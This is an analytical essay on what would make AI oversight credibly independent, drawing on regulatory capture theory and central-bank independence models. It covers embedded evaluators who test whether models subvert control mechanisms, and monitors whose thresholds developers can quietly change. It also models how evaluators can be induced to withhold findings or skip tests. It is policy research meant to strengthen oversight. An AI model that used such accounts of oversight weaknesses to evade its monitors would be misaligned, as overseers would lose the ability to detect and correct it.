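# What would make an AI oversight system credibly independent of its creators

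## What an AI oversight system is, and who might control it

An AI oversight system monitors a powerful AI on behalf of people who cannot monitor it themselves. It may be software that reads another model's output, a team of outside researchers working in a company's office, a board of directors, a licensed auditor or a public regulator. In most cases, an AI developer or a government set up the system and also pays for it, gives it access, or decides whether it continues. This raises the questions of whether the overseer can contradict its founder and whether outsiders have reason to believe that it would.

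Under a pilot announced in November 2026, six people from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for hidden misbehaviour, are to spend four months inside OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They will investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to keep them aligned or under control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If they find that a model close to release does this, and the finding stands, OpenAI can delay the release and lose revenue, or sell a product that testers it invited have called unsafe. OpenAI also chose the testers, has a say in what they may look at, and can ask for redactions. It may well behave impeccably, but a reassuring report from the team is worth something only if a damning one would also have been published, and readers can't check that from the report itself.

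An *oversight system* in the full sense consists of the monitor (people, software or both) and the body that runs it and acts on its findings. Apollo's team can report, but OpenAI decides what happens to the model, so part of this oversight system is inside the company it oversees. The *creator* is whoever built, chartered or funds the system. *Capture* occurs when an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees, or of the government of the day, instead of its mandate.

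*Legal* (or *de jure*) independence is what statutes, charters or contracts grant, and *actual* (*de facto*) independence is what the overseer shows in practice. An overseer can easily have one without the other. *Independence and Institutional Design*, by the legal scholar Conti-Brown (2020), gives the example of a company director who plays golf with the chief executive. The director may pass every legal test of independence and still be unable to judge fairly a deal in which the chief executive has a stake.

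### Developers on one side, governments on the other

People who call for independent AI oversight usually mean independence from AI companies. An overseer can be independent of those companies but not of governments, or the reverse.

The US government's testing body for AI models does not belong to any developer. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by November 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It was then nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department, but PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that month that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the division had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its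 research.

Its leadership troubles went back to the spring, when Collin Burns, appointed to run it, left in less than a week. Citing the Washington Post's unnamed sources, the Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reports in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* that Burns lost the job over past work at Anthropic, a developer then in conflict with the administration. A rule against industry influence would cover a past job at a developer. If the sources are right, that job also gave the administration grounds to remove someone it distrusted for its own reasons.

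The two kinds of independence can conflict, because an overseer often gets protection from one side by depending on the other. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a June 2026 discussion draft of a federal AI law that would have had this same institute license private auditors of AI models. A federally licensed auditor could survive losing a developer's goodwill but not the institute's, and the institute was soon reporting to the White House. A private evaluator with no government licence or money has less to fear from a ministry, but it gets access only when a developer grants it.

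### The arrangements in use in late 2026

| Arrangement | Who created it | Who pays | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own monitoring model | The developer | The developer | The developer, at any time |
| Company board or trust | Founders or shareholders, through the company's charter | The company | Whoever can amend the charter |
| Invited or embedded evaluator | Private founders; the developer sets up each engagement | Outside funders or the developer | The developer, by withdrawing access |
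| Licensed auditor | Private founders, under a government scheme | Usually the audited company, though payment rules are unsettled | The licensing body; the client too, where audits are voluntary |
| Government institute or regulator | A legislature or an executive | Mostly taxpayers | The legislature or executive that set it up |

A monitoring model reads what another model does, in training or in use, and flags apparent misbehaviour. Because the developer builds and runs the monitor, it can change the monitor without anyone else knowing. Outsiders are starting to gain some access, however. OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to a further assessment of its monitors by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models (terms quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

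Boards of directors, a much older device, watch managers on the shareholders' behalf. A developer can add a trust whose trustees choose some of the directors but don't share in the profits. Conti-Brown takes up a 1991 complaint by the law professors Ronald Gilson and Reinier Kraakman that directors from outside the company tended to be closer to the managers they were supposed to watch than to the shareholders they served.

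Outside evaluators used to test a model for a few weeks before its release, if the developer invited them. In autumn 2026 some became *embedded evaluators*, who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic announced such access for METR in October, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in November. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's terms much more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive had promised.

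METR is probably more vulnerable over access than over money. It reported in August 2026 that it had raised funding commitments of about $71 million in six months. But Gyges (2026) pointed out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use their private information, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026).

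Few licensed auditors are operating yet. They are usually called *independent verification organizations* (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems or developers against set criteria. Several US states passed laws on such auditing in 2026, and California's lets companies decide whether to hire an IVO.

A government institute tests and advises, while a regulator can also give orders. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Mythos and Fable. It lifted the directive within the month, once the commerce secretary said he was satisfied with the company's safety plans. By Сизов's account, the department's own testing institute was not central to the episode. The government had the power to act on a safety finding, but the people responsible for producing such findings did not hold that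 power. A regulator created by statute could both produce findings and act on them, but how well a US statute can protect the head of such an agency from the president now depends on the Supreme Court's 2026 rulings.

### How capture works

The economist George Stigler gave capture theory its standard form in 1971. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes Stigler's claim that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and serves mainly the industry's benefit. In this theory, firms capture their regulator because they have more reason to make an effort than the public does. Suppose a licensing rule moves $100 million a year from 50 million customers to five firms. Each firm gains $20 million and will readily spend a few million to keep the rule, while each customer loses $2 and will probably never learn that the rule exists. Officials hear from the firms every week and almost never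 from the customers, so they can drift towards the firms' view without anyone paying a bribe.

In this classic version, the captured regulator regulates too much, using licences and standards that keep newcomers out and protect existing firms. Later work added regulators who do too little, rules that nobody enforces, and agencies with no budget. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) cover all of these cases by defining capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Failed lobbying does not count, nor does a bad rule that companies did not influence. Some influence is welcome, because companies know things that regulators need to know.

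The first condition is the difficult one, because diagnosing capture requires agreement on what the public interest is. Wei and colleagues asked their interviewees what AI regulation should be for and got 14 different goals. An overseer with a written mandate is easier to judge, because its conduct can at least be compared with the mandate.

The same study is still the most useful source of evidence on the channels of influence, though it is old for this field. Its lead author held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society. Most were American, and none then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Each expert saw a table of possible channels and said which ones mattered. The final table lists 15 channels.

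- *Agenda-setting* came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Companies shape which problems policymakers discuss and which measurements count as success.
- *Advocacy*, meaning lobbying, private meetings, dinners and the like, came up in 13.
- *Academic capture* came up in 10. Companies fund research and supply the computing power that university laboratories lack.
- *Information management* came up in 9. Companies know far more about their systems than governments do, and choose what to release.

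Seven experts also raised *status*, the influence that admired engineers and executives have on officials. Only four thought donations and gifts were important at the time, and nobody mentioned private threats. This suggests that influence over AI policy came mostly through what officials knew and whom they listened to, and less through money. However, the sample was small and partly a convenience sample, and the number of interviews in which a channel came up does not measure how effective it was.

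Two other findings don't fit the way people often use the word "capture". Most of the interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. Most also feared rules that were too weak, and only three discussed companies using regulation to hold off competitors, which is the outcome in Stigler's original model.

Newer work is broader but harder to rely on. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, list 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Influence over public discussion was again among the most common categories, alongside evasion or self-serving readings of existing law. The most frequent justification was that regulation stifles innovation. But 25 of the articles came from a collection that experts had compiled on the subject, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from around three AI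 summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second, so the results depend heavily on which articles were chosen. The mechanisms were also difficult to identify. Before discussing their choices, the two readers of each article had picked identical mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. Birhane and colleagues say they are not measuring how much capture occurs.

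Both studies are about policy, but the channels they describe apply fairly well to the narrower case of overseeing AI models. Wei and colleagues include the capture of private auditors, and one route they describe is auditors and company staff going to the same events. Embedding evaluators in a company brings the two groups closer still. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that seating auditors among employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". METR has disclosed, in a passage that Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. A ban on owning shares, or on payment that depends on the result, would therefore leave much of the influence in place, though none of the evidence here shows that an evaluator has softened a finding.

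### Independent from whom, for what, and by what means

Conti-Brown argues that describing an institution as "independent" is incomplete without saying from whom. For example, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency created after the 2008 financial crisis, was much less independent of the president than of Congress. Congress funded it out of the Federal Reserve's budget so that later majorities in Congress could not use funding to pressure it, and the bureau did not change course when control of Congress changed in 2010. After the 2016 election, a new president could appoint new leadership, and the bureau's priorities changed.

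The purpose of independence also needs stating. Conti-Brown sorts purposes into three broad groups: getting expert work done without political interference, keeping people with a personal stake away from a decision, and keeping partisan politics out of it. The last group includes a variety that closely fits AI developers, in which an institution needs independence from the party that designed it. Conti-Brown calls this *Odyssean* independence, after Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens. A developer that sincerely wants a check on its future self is in that position, and the check has to hold even when the developer changes its mind.

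Expecting one kind of separation to serve every purpose causes problems, and Conti-Brown calls this habit *independence accretion*. Outside directors are useful for policing conflicts of interest because they stand apart from management. If they must also become full-time experts on the company, they grow closer to the managers and get worse at policing. Embedded evaluators face the same tension, I think more sharply, because nobody can assess a frontier model well without spending a lot of time with the people who built it.

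Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially or operationally. An open letter with more than 100 signatories, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), also calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and have no other significant business with the developer. The financial conditions guard against subtle forms of bribery, but they do not stop a developer from ending the arrangement, which takes a different kind of protection.

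### The levers a creator holds

A creator that receives an unwelcome report can respond in several ways. It can change the statute, charter or contract that gives the overseer its powers. It can replace the overseer's head or leave the job open. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in July that CAISI had no permanent head, and it still had none in November. The creator can also cut the budget, decline to renew a contract, narrow the evaluators' access or take back their badges.

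The fifth lever is the software. If the monitor is a program, its creator may be able to retrain it, raise the threshold at which it sounds an alarm, or change which records it reads. A creator who is blocked from using one lever can turn to another. The consumer bureau's protected budget, for example, did nothing to protect its leadership. Some levers are also easier for outsiders to see than others. A legislature repeals a law in public, and journalists usually notice when an agency's head is removed, but only a handful of engineers may know that an alarm threshold has changed.

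## Why promises of independent oversight fail: two economic models

A creator that holds all these levers can still promise, perhaps sincerely, not to use them. Economists have described two ways such a promise fails. Once others have relied on the promise, the creator may benefit from breaking it. Or the creator may keep its word, but the company under supervision makes silence more attractive to the overseer than an honest report. A remedy for one problem often does nothing for the other and sometimes makes it worse.

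### The creator who changes its mind

Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) explains why even a well-meaning government breaks promises. In one example, a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not build levees there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they can see that once the houses are standing, it will be sensible to protect them, so they build on the flood plain and the government builds the levees. This problem is called *time inconsistency* because the best policy to announce is no longer the best to carry out once others have acted. Patents pose the same problem. Once somebody has invented a product, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but inventors who expected that would invent less.

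The government in these examples is honest and plans ahead. Its goals stay the same, and it may predict the future correctly. Kydland and Prescott attribute the problem to the lack of any mechanism that makes later policymakers consider how expectations about their choices affected people's earlier decisions.

A developer that promises to obey an overseer is in much the same position. Early on, it wants customers, legislators and its own staff to believe that it would hold back a model the overseer rejected, because that belief brings in business and may keep regulation light. By the time the overseer rejects a model, the developer already has most of those benefits but still faces the cost of delaying the release.

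Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, worked through the arithmetic for inflation. A government can raise employment for a while by producing more inflation than people expected. In each period it bears a cost of

z = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and a and b are positive numbers. The first term is the harm from inflation, which rises faster than inflation itself. The second is the benefit from a surprise. Once people have formed their expectations, the government takes πᵉ as given and picks the π that makes z smallest. One more point of inflation adds aπ of harm and b of benefit, so the government keeps going until aπ = b, which means π = b/a.

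But people can do the same calculation, so they expect inflation of b/a from the start. Because nobody is surprised, the second term is zero, and the country has inflation of b/a without any benefit. Economists call this excess the *inflation bias*. With a = 1 and b = 4, the possible outcomes are as follows.

| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government breaks a promise that people believed | 0 | 4 | −8 |
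| Something binds the government to zero inflation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The government chooses freely, and people know it | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The government would most like the outcome in the top row, but because it is free to pursue that outcome, it ends up in the bottom row. In AI oversight, the bottom row corresponds to a developer that pays for an evaluator whose reassurances nobody believes.

Fear of losing its reputation might restrain the government. Barro and Gordon suppose that after a broken promise people expect the high inflation rate for one period and then trust the government again. By breaking a promise of zero inflation, the government gains 8 now and loses 8 in the next period. Because a later loss weighs less than a present gain, the government would break the promise, and people foresee this and don't believe it.

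A less ambitious promise can be credible. Suppose the government promises an inflation rate m between zero and b/a, and values next period's losses at a fraction q of today's. It gains (a/2)(b/a − m)² by breaking the promise and loses q(a/2)[(b/a)² − m²] from the punishment. The punishment is large enough to deter it when m is at least (b/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q). With b/a = 4, a patient government (q = 0.9) can credibly promise inflation as low as about 0.2, while an impatient one (q = 0.5) can go no lower than about 1.3. Longer punishments would make stricter promises credible.

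This suggests that a developer's reputation offers some protection, but the least when the pressure is greatest. A company that is short of cash, or a few weeks ahead of a rival, cares little about what people will think of it next year. It can probably still make a believable promise to delay a release by a fortnight, but a promise to shelve its flagship model needs more than reputation to support it.

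### Handing the decision to someone with other priorities

A rule written in advance would solve the simplest form of the problem. Debelle and Fischer point out in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be* that a fixed rule needs only a technical office to apply it, not an independent central bank. The reason for having an independent decision-maker is that events may arise that nobody foresaw when writing the rule.

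Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed giving the decision to a "conservative" central banker, who dislikes inflation more than society does. Eijffinger and Hoeberichts (1998) simplify the model in *The trade off between central bank independence and conservativeness*. We can simplify it further by assuming that society cares equally about inflation and unemployment, and that one point of surprise inflation lowers unemployment by one point. The banker puts a weight of 1 + ε on inflation, while society puts a weight of 1. After people have formed their expectations, a shock hits employment, and the banker decides how much of it to absorb with extra inflation. Average inflation equals the normal unemployment rate divided by 1 + ε, and the share of the shock that ends up in unemployment is (1 + ε)/(2 + ε).

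If the normal unemployment rate is 4%, a banker who shares society's priorities (ε = 0) produces 4% inflation and lets half of each shock through to unemployment. A conservative banker with ε = 3 reduces inflation to 1% but lets four-fifths of each shock through. One who cares only about inflation reduces it to zero but lets every shock through in full. Delegation therefore reduces the inflation bias but worsens the response to shocks, and removing the bias completely isn't worth the harm. Rogoff found that the ideal banker places a large but finite weight on inflation.

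Eijffinger and Hoeberichts then add independence as a separate number, γ, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the bank decides without interference. Policy depends on the product γε. A bank with a γ of 0.5 and an ε of 6 behaves like a fully independent bank with an ε of 3, so a government can make up for weak independence by appointing stricter people. The product is zero if either number is zero, so a completely free overseer makes no difference if it has exactly its creator's priorities, and neither does a very strict one that nobody has to obey.

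For AI, this means that an evaluator who worries about safety more than the developer does is useful for that reason, and a developer's complaint that its evaluator is overcautious does not by itself show that anything has gone wrong. But a strict overseer can also do harm. If attackers were exploiting a security hole and a new model were the quickest way to find and close similar ones, an overseer chosen for its caution would probably hold the model back too long.

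*Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (Walsh, 1995) seemed to offer a way out of this trade-off by having the government tie the central banker's pay to the inflation rate. In Barro and Gordon's formula, a penalty of b for each point of inflation exactly cancels the benefit of surprise inflation, so the banker chooses zero inflation. Walsh showed that the right contract also leaves the banker free to respond properly to shocks.

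The difficulty is who enforces the contract. McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, objected that the contract only relocates the problem, since a government that wants surprise inflation has no reason to fine the bank for creating it. The economist Piga summarises Jensen's related 1997 argument that governments can always renegotiate the contract once people have formed their expectations. Contracts with Walsh's penalties also seem to be very rare. Pohoață, Diaconașu and Negru (2023), in *The independence of Central Banks, a reductio ad impossibile*, claim that nobody has ever seen such a contract, but this is an overstatement, because Debelle and Fischer describe the Reserve Bank of New Zealand as having its goals set out in a contract with the government.

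McCallum's objection applies fully to developers. A company can set a policy that it will pay a large fine if it ignores its evaluator, then later waive the fine. The fine restrains the company only if someone who does not gain from the release collects it.

### An override that costs something

In 1992, Susanne Lohmann proposed a compromise in which the government appoints a conservative central banker and can overrule the banker, but suffers a penalty whenever it does. In ordinary times, the government leaves the bank alone even when it disagrees, because getting its way is worth less than avoiding the penalty. In an emergency, it would accept the penalty and overrule the banker. The banker knows this and gives way first, so the bank responds proportionately more strongly to large shocks than to small ones.

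The same logic applies to an AI developer. Suppose an overseer warns against releasing a model, and releasing it anyway would gain the developer $50 million but cost it $30 million through damage to its reputation. The developer overrides the warning because it would still come out $20 million ahead. Now suppose it has left a $60 million deposit with an outside body and forfeits the deposit if it overrides. The same release would leave it $40 million worse off, so it waits. It overrides only when the gain exceeds the combined loss of $90 million. If the release were worth $120 million, perhaps because customers urgently needed the model to fix a security hole, the developer would forfeit the deposit and still be $30 million ahead.

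The example also shows weaknesses in the idea. The threshold depends on what the developer gains, but the overseer's warning is about harm to other people. A gain of 120 exceeds the threshold whether it comes from a real emergency or from beating a rival to market. The deposit also deters less as the business grows. If the market triples, the release that was worth 50 is worth 150, and the developer will readily forfeit the 60. And the developer loses the 30 in reputation only if outsiders hear about the warning. If they don't, the threshold falls from 90 to 60.

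A long record without overrides does not prove that the overseer is independent, because the overseer may back down in advance. The record could mean that the creator respects the overseer's judgement, or that the overseer has learned which warnings to withhold.

Some countries have versions of Lohmann's arrangement. According to Mihov and Sibert's *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees* (2002), New Zealand's government can override its central bank in an economic crisis, and the British Treasury can instruct the Bank of England for a limited time in "extreme economic circumstances". They argue that nobody can define such circumstances precisely, so an opportunistic government may claim they exist whenever it likes. They also find Lohmann's assumptions implausible. The model requires that the government can choose exactly how conservative its banker is and exactly what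 an override costs, and that the public believes the government would step in during an emergency and only then.

Mihov and Sibert prefer a committee with overlapping terms. In their model, two people set inflation, and each serves for two periods. "Hawks" always vote for zero inflation, while "doves" would like to surprise the public with inflation. The public sees the votes but doesn't know who is a hawk and who is a dove. A newly appointed dove therefore has a reason to vote like a hawk, because a reputation for toughness keeps expected inflation low and makes a later surprise more effective. It votes for inflation in its first period only if there is a large enough shock. The committee is therefore fairly strict in normal times and flexible in bad ones, and the government has no override to abuse. However, a dove in its final period always votes for inflation because it no longer has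 a reputation to protect. An evaluator in the last months of a contract, or with a job offer in hand, may be in a similar position.

### The supervisor who is bought

So far the overseer has been honest and the creator has been the problem. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) deals with the opposite case. A *principal* hires a *supervisor* to find out what an *agent* is doing. In Tirole's example, the agent is a factory worker, and the supervisor is an engineer who inspects a sample of the worker's output and reports the number of faulty pieces.

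If the worker can't secretly reward the engineer, a flat salary is enough, because the engineer earns the same whatever the report says and has no reason to lie. Once secret rewards are possible, the engineer can understate the faults so that the worker avoids a pay cut, and the two share the gain. In the most extreme version of Tirole's model, where the principal sees only the report, the engineer becomes useless because the principal can't get the information at any price. The principal does better if it can later observe something connected with true quality and make the engineer's pay depend on it.

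Most of these secret rewards are not money. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting agency and the French state tobacco monopoly. Crozier found that foremen mostly sided with their workers and that it was hard to learn from them what was going on in their workshops. People who work together for years can do each other favours and count on getting them back. Tirole suggests this is one reason organisations use outside consultants and some civil services keep moving their officials around.

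Jean-Jacques Laffont and Tirole applied the theory to regulatory capture in 1991, in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*. In their model, the principal is a legislature, the supervisor is a regulatory agency and the agent is a firm that knows its own costs. The agency sometimes finds proof that the firm could produce more cheaply than it admits. The agency can hide this proof but cannot forge it, and the firm would lose profits if the legislature saw it. To keep the agency honest, the legislature has to make reporting worth at least as much to the agency as what the firm would give it for silence.

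With repeat inspections added, the condition for an honest report is

R + pF ≥ kV

Here V is the most the supervised party would spend to keep a finding quiet, k is the fraction of that spending that has value to the supervisor, and R is the supervisor's reward for reporting. The left side also includes pF, where p is the chance that a *back-check* (a repeat inspection by someone else) exposes the silence, and F is the penalty that would follow.

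The fraction k is usually below 1 because favours lose value when transferred. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) attributes part of this loss to the supervisor's dislike of risk and finds that the loss varies with the size of the stakes.

For an invented AI case, again in millions of dollars, suppose an evaluator finds a dangerous behaviour, and publishing the finding would cost the developer 100. The developer would never hand over cash, but it can renew the evaluator's testing contract for several years, and it hires many people with this experience. Much of what it spends this way pays for real work, so 100 of spending is worth perhaps 40 to the evaluator and its staff. An honest report earns the evaluator 5 in reputation for rigour. If someone re-examines one evaluation in ten, and being caught would cost the evaluator 100 in lost business, honesty is worth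 5 + 10 = 15 to the evaluator. This is well short of 40, so the evaluator has a reason to keep quiet. Nobody needs to make an offer, because evaluators can notice who gets invited back.

Re-examining four evaluations in ten would bring the left side to 45, enough to make honest reporting the better choice for the evaluator. But if the finding threatened 300 of revenue instead of 100, silence would be worth 120 to the evaluator, and even checking every report would bring the left side only to 105. The evaluator, a small organisation, cannot lose more than it has, while the developer's stake has no such limit. Penalties and back-checks, which economists have tried on pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, may therefore not be enough alone when one side is so much richer.

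Making the favours less valuable may work better. A rule could bar the evaluator from other business with the developer, and bar its staff from taking jobs there for a few years. That might lower k from 0.4 to 0.1. Silence in the 300 case would then be worth only 30, and checking one report in four would be enough.

Using several evaluators also makes their silence more expensive to buy. In the original example, the developer has to spend 37.5 to silence one evaluator, since 0.4 × 37.5 = 15. If three evaluators have each found the problem and each could publish it, the developer has to silence all three, which costs 112.5, more than the 100 it would save.

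Laffont and Tirole's legislature can also reduce V by writing a less generous contract, so that less profit depends on what the agency hides. The equivalent for AI would be to attach milder consequences to each finding. A developer will spend less to avoid a two-week delay than to avoid a cancelled product. But milder consequences also reduce the protection that a true warning provides.

Tirole's theory is probably too pessimistic about AI evaluators, because it assumes the supervisor cares only about income. Someone who took the job out of worry about dangerous AI would value exposing it at much more than 5. The theory may be too optimistic in another respect. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes paying a supervisor to misreport a finding from paying it not to look. An evaluator that agrees to leave out a certain kind of test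 will have no findings from it to conceal. A back-check that compares the evaluator's report with its own records would find no discrepancy, and only someone who inspected the model afresh would notice the gap.

The assumption that nobody can forge evidence also matters. *Moral Hazard in Hierarchies and Soft Information* (Angelucci and Russo, 2012) studies supervision where nobody can verify the supervisor's information. Much of the evidence about AI models can't be verified either, because it rests on someone's interpretation of why a model did what it did. Paying evaluators for alarming reports would then lead them to write such reports whether or not there was cause for alarm. Rewards for reporting work only if they go to findings that someone else has reproduced.

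### Remedies that pull against each other

Protected budgets, fixed terms and rules that make the inspector hard to override address time inconsistency. They do little about collusion, because an inspector whom nobody can dismiss may still hope for a job at the company. Back-checks and rewards for reporting help against collusion, but they don't stop a creator from reading an honest report and releasing the model anyway.

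Long terms protect an overseer from its creator, but they can also make collusion easier if they keep the same people next to the same developer for years, because long relationships encourage the exchange of favours Tirole describes. An obvious compromise is to appoint people to the overseeing body for long terms but post them to any one company only briefly. Apollo Research's four months inside OpenAI look short enough by this standard, but the relationship extends beyond those months if the team hopes to be asked back.

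The choice of overseers affects both problems. An overseer who gives safety more weight than the developer does is like Rogoff's conservative central banker, and is also harder to bribe because reporting honestly matters more to them. This helps only as long as the overseer has some influence over what happens.

In *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation*, Jamison (2026) describes regulatory independence as a bundle of features and argues that when one weakens, others should make up for it. For example, rules that nobody can change for a set period can partly replace protection against dismissal. Jamison is mainly concerned with companies that invest heavily before the government changes the rules, but the same reasoning applies to a public that relies on a developer's promises. Substitution has limits, however. Protection against dismissal can't make up for an overseer's unchecked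 hope of future contracts, because the people who could dismiss the overseer are different from those who could offer the contracts.

### Where the central bank comparison breaks down

Economists disagree about how well independence has worked for central banks. Dziuda and Pflueger (2026) call it widely successful, though apparently under threat. In *Estimating the Effect of Central Bank Independence on Inflation*, Baumann, Schomaker and Rossi (2021) found no strong support for the claim that long independence necessarily lowers inflation. Even if independence has worked well for central banks, AI oversight lacks several things that they have.

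The most important is a number that anyone can look up, such as last year's inflation rate. Walsh's contract pays the banker according to inflation, and Barro and Gordon's punishment depends on people noticing that it was higher than the government had promised. *Optimal Contracts and Inflation Targets Revisited*, a paper for a 2024 conference at Sweden's central bank, describes accountability for inflation performance as one of the central mechanisms of a successful monetary framework. AI safety has no agreed measure of this kind. A year without a disaster may reflect good oversight or good luck, and a developer can train a model to do well on a known test. The 14 different goals in Wei and colleagues' interviews suggest that people don't even agree on what to measure.

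This affects how much independence an evaluator ought to have. Debelle and Fischer distinguish *goal independence*, the freedom to choose a goal, from *instrument independence*, the freedom to choose how to reach it. New Zealand's central bank had only the second, because the government set its goal. Where nobody has written down what "safe enough" means, an AI evaluator ends up choosing its own goal, even if nobody wanted to give it that power. Debelle and Fischer think a central bank can be too independent, and that it needs a clear mandate and accountability for its actions. It is harder to hold an evaluator to account for missing a target it set itself.

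Measuring how oversight is conducted can partly substitute for measuring safety. Outsiders can check whether the evaluator ran the tests it had announced, whether its report came out on the agreed date, and whether the developer released a model despite a published warning. A developer could pass all these checks with a dangerous model, but people would notice if it broke its promises.

Barro and Gordon also assume that the public understands the government's incentives. In their model, a government can profit from broken promises only while it can deceive people, which isn't long. Most readers of an AI safety report cannot tell what the evaluator left out, so a developer with a compliant evaluator might stay in the top row of the table for years, with trust it has not earned. The threat of losing its reputation also restrains a developer only if it expects to need that reputation later,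 and a developer that expects its next model to decide the competition may not.

A central bank, moreover, can raise the interest rate without anyone's agreement. Most AI evaluators can only write a report, so in Eijffinger and Hoeberichts' terms their γ is close to zero. Making them stricter therefore does little. Giving them a formal say over releases would do more, even if the developer kept a costly override.

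Finally, an AI developer may both create the oversight and be subject to it. In Tirole's model, the principal wants the truth and is willing to pay for it. But a developer that hires its own evaluator chooses the reward for an honest report, R, and would gain from the evaluator's silence. It can set R at zero and refuse back-checks, so it doesn't need to bribe anyone.

OpenAI's arrangements in 2024 came close to this. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) describes an internal Safety Advisory Group that reviewed evidence of dangerous capabilities and decided whether to send it to the company's leaders and board. The chief executive appointed its members after consulting the board, they rotated every year, and the company's published framework gave them no protection against removal. The board therefore relied on the chief executive's own appointees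 for information it might need against him. An earlier board had tried to use its powers by dismissing the chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023, but within days he was back and the board was out. The overseers lost their seats for acting, whereas Lohmann's scheme depends on the creator being worse off for overriding the overseer.

A legislature or an outside fund could take over as principal, so that the company that benefits from silence would no longer be the one paying for honest reports and ordering the back-checks. But the new principal would also be a creator of the oversight system, and it too could change its mind.

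## Legal protection: terms of office, dismissal and the final word

A legislature that pays for honest reports can stop itself or a later government from changing its mind by writing the overseer's protections into law. These cover how long the head serves, what would justify dismissal, and who decides when the overseer and the government disagree. Economists have spent more than thirty years scoring such laws for central banks and testing whether higher scores lead to lower inflation. On balance they probably do, but slowly and only in some countries. There is little separate evidence for the most debated protection, the rule against dismissing the head. Since June 2026, the US Congress has probably been unable to give that protection to the heads of most regulators.

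### Scoring a central bank's charter

Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, read the central bank laws of up to 72 countries and coded 16 features of each, in four groups. They scored each feature from 0 (least independent) to 1 (most independent). They chose to code only the written law, not how governments applied it.

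| Group | Features | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Length of term; who appoints; grounds for dismissal; whether the head may hold another government office | 0.20 |
| Policy formulation | Who sets monetary policy; who has the final word in a conflict; whether the bank has a role in the government's budget | 0.15 |
| Objectives | How clearly the law puts stable prices first | 0.15 |
| Lending to the government | Eight limits on whether, how much and on what terms the bank may lend | 0.50 |

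In the 1980s, West Germany had the highest score, 0.69, and Poland the lowest, 0.10. The United States scored 0.48. Half the weight goes to lending because a government that can borrow freely from its central bank can pay its bills with new money, even if the governor objects.

The chief executive group is the easiest to apply to AI. For example, one minister might appoint an *inspector* for five years and be able to dismiss them at will. A joint council of the overseer's board, the executive and the legislature might appoint a *commissioner* for more than eight years, and nobody could dismiss the commissioner for reasons of policy. Neither official could hold another government office.

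| Feature | Inspector | Commissioner |
|---|---|---|
| Length of term | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Who appoints | 0 | 0.75 |
| Grounds for dismissal | 0 | 0.83 |
| No other government office | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.375 | 0.895 |

The chief executive group makes up a fifth of the index, so the gap between these two officials would change the total by only about 0.10. The inspector's score is also too high. Two-thirds of it comes from the ban on a second job, and most of the rest comes from the five-year term, which offers little protection if the minister can end it at any time.

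Adrian, Khan and Menand (2024), in *A New Measure of Central Bank Independence*, object to the index on these grounds. In their view, a meaningful term and protection from dismissal at will are each little help to a chief executive's independence without the other. They therefore score the two together, and the inspector would fail. They also object that the 1992 index ignores the rest of the bank's board and the bank's control of its own budget, and that its weights are subjective. They replaced those weights using a survey of 87 respondents, mostly central bank governors and their chief lawyers. That is an improvement in one way, but central bankers have an interest in what counts as independence. Jung, Romelli and Farvaque, in *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?*, note that the survey may have introduced its own bias.

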